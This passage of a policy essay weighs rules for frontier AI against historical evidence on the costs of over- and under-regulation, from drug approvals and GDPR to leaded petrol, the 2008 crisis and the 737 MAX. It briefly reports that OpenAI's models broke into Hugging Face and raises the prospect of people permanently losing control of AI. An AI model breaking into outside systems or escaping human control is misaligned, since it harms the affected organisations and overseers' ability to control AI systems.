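A tax equal to the damage a product causes fails if the developer is too optimistic. Suppose a product would earn its developer 10 and might cause damage of 100. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 20% and expects a tax bill of 20, so it thinks the product should stay off the market. The developer puts the chance at 2%, expects a bill of 2 and releases the product. A tax six times as large would stop this developer, who would then expect a bill of 12. But it would also stop a developer who correctly put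 the chance of the same damage at 5%, and whose product was worth releasing.

The regulator could instead charge for the expected damage in advance, using its own estimate of the danger. But an optimistic developer expects its tests to go well, so it overestimates the profit from testing and would test on too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know how optimistic each developer was, and developers could reduce their bills by pretending to be more worried than they were.

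Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend regulating testing and release separately. The regulator first either allows a full release or limits the number of users. After seeing the results, it approves the product or makes the developer withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because it sets the limit according to its own beliefs. This approach also works when a developer can't afford to pay for the damage.

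But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer is wrong, not the regulator. They measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so they can show how a regulator should act on its beliefs but not whether those beliefs are right. A regulator that is too pessimistic would follow the same procedure and keep good products off the market. Their model also has only one developer, so it omits the added pressure from rivals to release early, which Choi and colleagues emphasise.

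### Where the three models conflict

| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans | Guerreiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people learn about harm | By waiting | By using AI widely | By testing AI on a limited number of users |
| Whether they can reverse adoption | Only in some industries | He considers both cases | Yes, in the main version |
| What goes wrong without a rule | Companies ignore some of the harm | Not the subject of the model | Developers ignore some of the harm and underestimate it |
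| Advice | Start slowly, then speed up | Adopt sooner if the harm is reversible | Test first, then decide on release |

The models also treat irreversible adoption differently. Guerreiro and colleagues treat it as a special case in which the future has no weight, so the regulator has no reason to test and simply allows or forbids the release. In Gans's model, a limited introduction can still be worthwhile because people can learn from it before the rest of the economy adopts the technology. Gans's approach seems more realistic for most products. Even if a hospital can't go back to its old records system, other hospitals can learn from its experience. An open-weight AI model is closer to the all-or-nothing case, since a release to a few people can quickly spread to everyone.

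None of these assumptions about learning fits every harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's is the least convincing for frontier AI. In their model, whether the technology is disastrous is fixed from the start, so each year without a disaster is evidence that it is safe. But a safe year with today's models is much weaker evidence about next year's, which may be able to do things that today's can't. Gans's assumption suits an AI tutor whose effect on students appears only after months in real classrooms, but not a model that is dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, as OpenAI's models were when they broke into Hugging Face. Of the three ways of learning, only testing before release could work in time for that kind of danger, though, as with sandboxes, a cap on the number of users would not be enough.

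### Testing rules against many futures

Three zones and three rules fit in a small table, but real policies have many more possible outcomes. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, uses computers to test policies against thousands of possible futures. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

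RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method as a cycle. People first agree on their goals and propose some policies. Analysts then run a computer model many times to see how each policy performs in each future, and look for conditions shared by the futures in which a policy fails. People can then improve the policy or decide that its weakness is acceptable, and run the tests again. Analysts might find, for example, that the provisional rule described earlier fails mainly when the regulator takes more than six months to react. Lawmakers could then give the regulator emergency powers and see whether that solved the problem.

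*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applies the method to AI's effects on growth and inequality. It compares 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation, distinguishing between improving already automated processes and automating work that people still do. Sytsma tested the packages across thousands of futures that varied in factors such as the speed of automation and how much it raises productivity, and recorded each package's regret and how often it met its goals.

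The best packages for every goal strongly encouraged improvements to processes that are already automated. Whether they also encouraged automating new tasks depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself. Researchers can study these two questions, which makes them more useful than a general argument about the future of AI. But the study is about income and inequality, so it does not show which safety rules are robust. A similar study of safety rules would need a model of how AI races go wrong, and experts disagree about that too.

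### Do the scenarios smuggle in the odds?

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough*, ask whether robust policies seem attractive only because people implicitly treat shares of scenarios as probabilities. Suppose analysts run 10,000 futures, with 9,000 in the innovation zone and 1,000 in the harmful-race zone, and count a policy as successful if it yields at least 60. Having no rule succeeds in 90% of the futures. With 5,000 of each, it would succeed in 50%. The 90% is impressive only to someone who thinks a future chosen at random from the analysts' set is a fair guide to what will happen. Sytsma defines robustness as "the probability of achieving desired outcomes across scenarios", although nobody knows how likely the scenarios are.

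The best reply is that analysts can use the runs to find out when a policy fails instead of counting how often it does, and the answer doesn't depend on how many runs of each kind they chose. Having no rule fails in a harmful race whether there are 1,000 such futures or 5,000. Lawmakers can then ask whether a harmful race is likely enough to matter, for example whether its chance is above the 12% at which the provisional rule becomes better than no rule. They still have to judge the odds, but they do so at the end, where everyone can see the judgment and argue about it. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* raises the question of whether robust decision making is a new standard for what makes a decision right. It is a good way of finding a policy's weak points whether or not it is such a standard.

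Mogensen and Thorstad also question whether people should settle for a policy that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Which rules qualify can depend heavily on the target that defines "good enough". In the example, only the strict rule meets a target of 45 in every zone. Both the strict and provisional rules meet a target of 0 in every zone, and the strict rule never meets a target of 80. A legislature could therefore get the result it wanted by choosing the target, so it should set the target before it sees the results, or try several targets.

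The reply about counting does not help with futures that nobody thought to include, or that somebody preferred to leave out. The worst-case and regret methods are especially vulnerable to this problem because one extra future can decide the result, however unlikely it is. Suppose someone adds a future in which the strict rule delays a vaccine during a pandemic and yields −1,000, while the provisional rule yields 40 and no rule yields 50. The provisional rule now has the best worst case as well as the smallest maximum regret. Somebody has to make a judgment about odds, even if a very rough one, to decide whether that future is credible enough to include, just as supporters of the precautionary principle have to judge which threats are credible.

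Governments can at least make this judgment openly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that they choose scenarios through an explicit and accountable process, and repeat it when conditions they monitor cross a threshold agreed in advance. Otherwise they may plan only for whichever risk is in the news. When considering an AI rule, governments could sensibly let its opponents add the scenarios in which they think it would do the most damage, and let its supporters add those in which they think having no rule would do the most damage.

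## What too much and too little regulation have cost

To use the break-even formula, lawmakers need a rough estimate of the loss from each mistake, and past cases give some idea of both. Economists have estimated what people lost when rules delayed drugs, discouraged phone apps or made nuclear reactors more expensive, and what they lost when governments acted late on leaded petrol and reckless lending. Few of these cases involved anything like a race, so some are much more useful than others for judging frontier AI.

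### Late drugs

In 1962 the US Congress began to require companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, which they already had to show. The classic study of the change is Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the 12 years before the law, but only about 16 a year in the eight years after it. Peltzman used earlier data to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to it. After accounting for what consumers saved by not buying useless drugs, he estimated that their net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their spending on medicines.

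In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas added a comparison that Peltzman lacked, with a country unaffected by the law. They used Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and to about a third in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had other causes, though the law may still have roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug.

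When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products that it had approved for safety alone before 1962, it found about 30% of them ineffective. This finding casts doubt on Peltzman's further claim that useless drugs had done consumers little harm. Under the older safety rule, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the approval of thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, when the sedative was already on sale in West Germany. We can see the benefit of that delay only because other countries allowed the drug, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide but, by the FDA's count, only 17 in the United States.

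A later reform makes it possible to compare both kinds of harm. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA has aimed to meet deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster approvals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even if the reform caused all the harm from drugs that companies submitted in this period and later withdrew as unsafe, they estimated the loss at most at about 56,000 years.

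The FDA made these gains without abandoning its standard of proof, so part of the earlier delay came from a shortage of staff. Similarly, if Congress requires AI tests before release but leaves CAISI with $15 million a year, companies may wait months for a test that takes weeks. Deadlines alone would be a poor remedy. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later.

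Advocates of light regulation cite larger losses. *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, attributes up to 15,000 deaths to the FDA's slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug. It also cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 extra road deaths and a 25% delay leads to 112,400. The driverless-car losses depend on how much safer the cars are than human drivers and on whether regulation is what delays them. Arizona welcomed tests with few restrictions from 2015, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the public there until 2020.

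### Missing apps and cautious firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies use personal data, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%.

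NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the apps that disappeared were mostly unpopular and together had about 3.3% of the market. The apps that developers never launched probably matter more. Developers can't easily tell which apps will succeed, so when they launch fewer apps, they produce fewer hits as well as fewer failures. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that users will eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

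*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* argues that Google, not the law, removed many of the apps that disappeared from its store. In December 2017, Google announced that it would remove apps that developers had not kept up to date. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day, over a month before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store had no comparable drop.

This criticism is weaker against the fall in new apps, because launches fell in Apple's store too. But they began to fall in 2017, before the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, which is plausible, but Apple also started rejecting apps made from commercial templates that year. Since the GDPR covers any app with European users, there is no obvious group of unaffected apps to use as a comparison. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law and one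 in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey is good evidence that the law had some effect, but it doesn't show that launches would otherwise have been twice as high.

The estimated loss to users also omits some of the privacy the law was meant to protect, because the model gives no value to privacy that users don't notice. Apps did become less intrusive, though this was partly the continuation of an existing trend.

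When a firm in France reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The impact of regulation on innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found that a smaller share of firms innovated just below this threshold. To check that the rules were the reason, they looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their existing export markets. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, as if they were avoiding growth.

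Aghion and colleagues calculate that the labor rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7%. The drop in innovation lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, and the loss to society is equivalent to at least 2.2% of consumption. The calculation leaves out whatever workers gain from safer workplaces and a voice in how the firm is run.

The French rules reduced only minor innovations. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to aim for an innovation big enough to justify the extra duties. This offers some reassurance to people who worry that AI rules will prevent breakthroughs. But AI laws with size thresholds could also discourage growth. A company with $490 million in revenue might hesitate to pass the $500 million at which California's heaviest duties begin, although the leading AI companies are already far above that amount.

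### How much regulation added to the cost of reactors

People who fear that safety rules could cripple a technology most often cite nuclear power. American reactors became much more expensive from the 1970s onwards, but it is hard to say how much of the increase regulation caused.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused 72% of the increase in plant construction costs between 1976 and 1987. New safety rules pushed these indirect costs up, but so did poor planning and low morale. The cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The paper attributes about 30% of that increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site.

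Designers also thickened the steel shell as part of a new cooling system that depends less on human operators. That change had a safety purpose but isn't counted in the 30%, so the true share could be higher. The containment building's direct cost was also only 3–4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, so the share for a whole plant could be quite different.

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modelled why a typical American plant of 1987 cost $1.31 billion more than a well-run one. They attribute 22% of the difference to the regulator and 41% to the design and management team. The well-run plant had to satisfy the regulator too, so the 22% excludes the cost of rules that burdened both plants equally and does not measure regulation's full share of the rise in nuclear costs. The split also depends on assumptions,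 such as that the regulator caused all the rework that came from starting construction with incomplete designs.

The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation. A narrower complaint is easier to support. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that new requirements often applied to plants already under construction, and that builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. A 1971 court decision led to revised rules that affected 88 reactors at once.

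Adaptive regulation could cause the same kind of waste, because it depends on changing the rules. A company might have to repeat months of work if a new standard took effect halfway through a model's development. But training a model takes far less time than building a reactor, so a regulator could usually limit a new standard to models that had not yet started training. The regulator could keep the power to act sooner against urgent dangers.

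Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by 2009, mostly by replacing coal. If rules made reactors so expensive that companies built fewer of them, some people died from air pollution as a result. But nobody knows how many reactor accidents the rules prevented.

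### Seventy years of leaded petrol

The harm from regulating too late can be just as hard to see while it builds up. In 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery making a new petrol additive. At a government conference the next year, scientists warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. After a short study, an expert committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. Sales resumed in 1926.

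For the next four decades, much of the research came from an industry-funded laboratory. The United States first limited lead in petrol in 1973 and banned it for ordinary road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after the conference. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*, estimate that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 each. They had no national blood tests from before 1976, so they estimated older people's exposure from the country's use of leaded petrol.

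The committee was right that the evidence was thin, because the poisoning of refinery workers did not prove that traffic fumes were dangerous. Its mistake was to leave the decision to later research without making sure that anyone independent would do that research. This supports Casper and colleagues' view that a government waiting for evidence about AI should require companies to disclose it. The case is not evidence about racing, because a single company, owned by General Motors and Standard Oil, controlled the additive.

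A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999.

### When rivals drove the risk

American mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis looks more like a harmful race. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012) used mortgage application records to show that established lenders lowered their standards when large new lenders entered an area. Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup, described the pressure on banks in July 2007: "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance".

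Competition also weakened the outside checks. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, but the borrower usually pays for the rating. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that company ratings became less informative as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two leaders. AI auditors could face similar pressure if developers can choose them, as the White House Accord allows, because the strictest auditors may lose customers. A regulator could prevent this by assigning an auditor to each developer.

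Some direct evidence suggests that removing rules made lending riskier. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending, while other lenders still had to obey them. In *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), Di Maggio and Kermani estimated that the exemption raised annual lending by 11% over the next two years. House prices and employment rose too, and then all three fell sharply. Congress faces a similar choice over state AI laws, and the lending case suggests that it should not block them until adequate federal rules are in force.

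Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum (2013), in *How Bad Was It?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated that the financial crisis cost the United States 40–90% of a year's output. Lax regulation caused only part of that loss. Economists also blame low interest rates, large inflows of foreign savings and government support for home ownership.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that rivalry can erode safety even in a strictly regulated industry. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 a US House committee named the pressure to compete with Airbus as one of the causes. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than fixing the fault beforehand would have.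 The prospect of such a loss did not make Boeing careful enough, presumably because its managers did not expect it. AI developers who are too optimistic about their models could make the same mistake.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

These cases could mislead, because anyone can pick examples to suit an argument. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) mostly collects missed warnings, such as those about leaded petrol, but one chapter, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, covers the opposite mistake, in which governments regulate a harmless activity. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 supposed cases.

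To count a case as a genuine false alarm, Hansen and Tickner required that a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and that scientists could later say with at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real. Only four cases passed:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 |
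| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four cases were a rule requiring warning labels on saccharin, limits on treating food with radiation, a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu. In the swine flu case, experts told President Ford it was "better to be safe than sorry", much as Sanders now says about AI. The government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated, and the campaign and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million.

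One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. That would have kept the option of vaccinating everyone without yet exposing anyone to the side effects. Officials rejected the idea because they thought distribution would take too long once an epidemic had started. Delay is also the main objection to preparing AI rules but not yet applying them.

There are few false alarms partly because of how the term is defined. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, there could be as many as 36 false alarms, or 41% of the list instead of 5%. The definition also leaves out rules that address a real danger but are too strict, which is the usual complaint about nuclear power regulation.

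Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for classing risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Some of the verdicts do look doubtful, such as listing monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the FDA considers safe, as a real risk. But Hansen and Tickner were clearly right to reject many of the claims of false alarm, such as those about global warming and the link between passive smoking and lung cancer.

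Even if all 88 cases were classified perfectly, they would not show how often precautionary rules are mistaken. Most came from a few critics of regulation, who had no reason to list rules that worked and could not list products that rules had kept from being invented. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but nobody has drawn a fair sample of either. The review does show that the evidence does not support many famous examples of over-regulation, so lawmakers should check such examples before relying on them.

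### What AI rules have cost so far

Most figures for the cost of AI regulation are forecasts, and most come from organisations with a stake in the result. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, a supplier would spend €6,000–7,000 on compliance and another €3,000–7,500 on verifying it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, used some of the same research to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The researchers replied that the think tank had misread their work, partly by assuming that companies weren't already doing any of the required tasks.

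More recent estimates are also hard to interpret. In November 2025 the Commission said its package of changes to digital laws would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers data and cybersecurity rules as well as the AI Act. In a 2025 survey for Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services, European businesses attributed about 40% of their technology spending to compliance. That share covers far more than AI rules, and the companies were estimating their own costs.

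In 2025, California's privacy agency estimated what businesses would spend to follow its rules on automated decisions, such as using software to choose whom to hire. It first expected them to spend $834 million in the first year, then lowered the estimate to $143 million after narrowing the rules. But the agency also predicted that the narrower rules would no longer apply to about 90% of the businesses originally covered, so most of the expected saving came from regulating fewer businesses. The estimate doesn't show what protection the public lost.

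None of these figures measures the cost of regulating the frontier race. For the leading developers, delay would probably cost much more than paperwork. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from its models and spends $10 million a year on audits and reports. If a compulsory test delayed a release and the delay cost the company 5% of a year's revenue, it would lose $500 million, 50 times what it spends on audits and reports. An estimate that counts only staff and auditors' fees could therefore miss nearly all of the cost.

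Some AI products have launched late in Europe. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after releasing it in the United States and Britain, and Apple's main AI features reached European iPhones about five months late. Data protection law delayed Bard, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules, so neither delay shows the effect of the AI Act. Companies also have an interest in blaming laws they want to change.

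Italy's data protection authority caused OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the block as a natural experiment and first reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. In a later version covering more than 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. The change is a good reason not to rely on a single early study of an AI rule's economic effects.

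The best evidence on investment again concerns the GDPR. Jia, Jin and Wagman estimated in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* that the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by about 18% relative to the United States. It is too early for a similar study of the AI Act, because its rules for high-risk systems have not taken effect. Europe's AI companies also attracted much less money than American ones long before the Act, so today's gap does not measure the Act's effect.

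### Harm blamed on missing AI rules

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch its GPT-4o model ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. If the allegation about testing is true, the race contributed to harm, and a rule requiring a minimum testing period might have helped.

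Other harms had less to do with racing. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter regulation of online platforms, estimated from a sample that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The EU's ban on AI apps that make fake nude images began to apply 11 months later. That was much faster than the regulation of leaded petrol, but the harm was also easy for everyone to see.

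It is often unclear whether a new rule would have prevented a given harm from AI. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises banks on fraud, forecast in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion in 2027. Fraud is already illegal, so much of this loss would come from weak enforcement rather than the lack of an AI law.

The harms people worry about most from frontier models have hardly begun to appear in the statistics. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without doing serious damage, so the breach would add almost nothing to a count of past losses. Its importance depends on what it implies about later models.

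### Putting the two sides together

Few studies count both the costs and the benefits of a rule. The US Office of Management and Budget has tried to do so for major federal rules, and in 2017 it estimated that those from the previous decade brought benefits of $219–695 billion a year and cost $59–88 billion. But the agencies that wrote the rules supplied the estimates, usually made before the rules took effect. Clean-air rules, whose benefits are unusually easy to count, accounted for most of the total.

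Forecasts can also exaggerate costs. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the forecast and actual costs of 28 rules, most of them environmental. Forecasters overestimated the total cost much more often than they underestimated it, partly because companies found cheaper ways to comply. Early forecasts for AI rules may be too high for the same reason, at least where they count only the cost of complying.

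A small yearly loss from over-regulation can add up to as much as a crisis. Estimates of what the 2008 crisis cost the United States range from roughly 40% to 90% of a year's output. If the French rules cost 2.2% of consumption every year, the total would reach 40% of a year's consumption after about 18 years and 90% after about 41. The comparison is crude, but it shows why lawmakers should not assume that under-regulation is always more expensive just because its costs arrive all at once.

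The lending and 737 MAX cases, where pressure from rivals weakened both the companies' caution and the outside checks, are the most relevant to competition between frontier developers. The drug studies help estimate what might be lost by testing models before release. The studies of apps and French firms concern ordinary regulation of large numbers of mostly small businesses. A rule could halve the number of new AI apps without slowing the leading developers at all, or slow those developers with little effect on app makers.

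These studies also cover only disasters that the world survived. The costs of those disasters are a reasonable guide to the harm AI could cause through accidents, fraud or even a financial crisis. But there is no past case from which to estimate the damage if people permanently lost control of AI, and the lack of one is not evidence that it can't happen.
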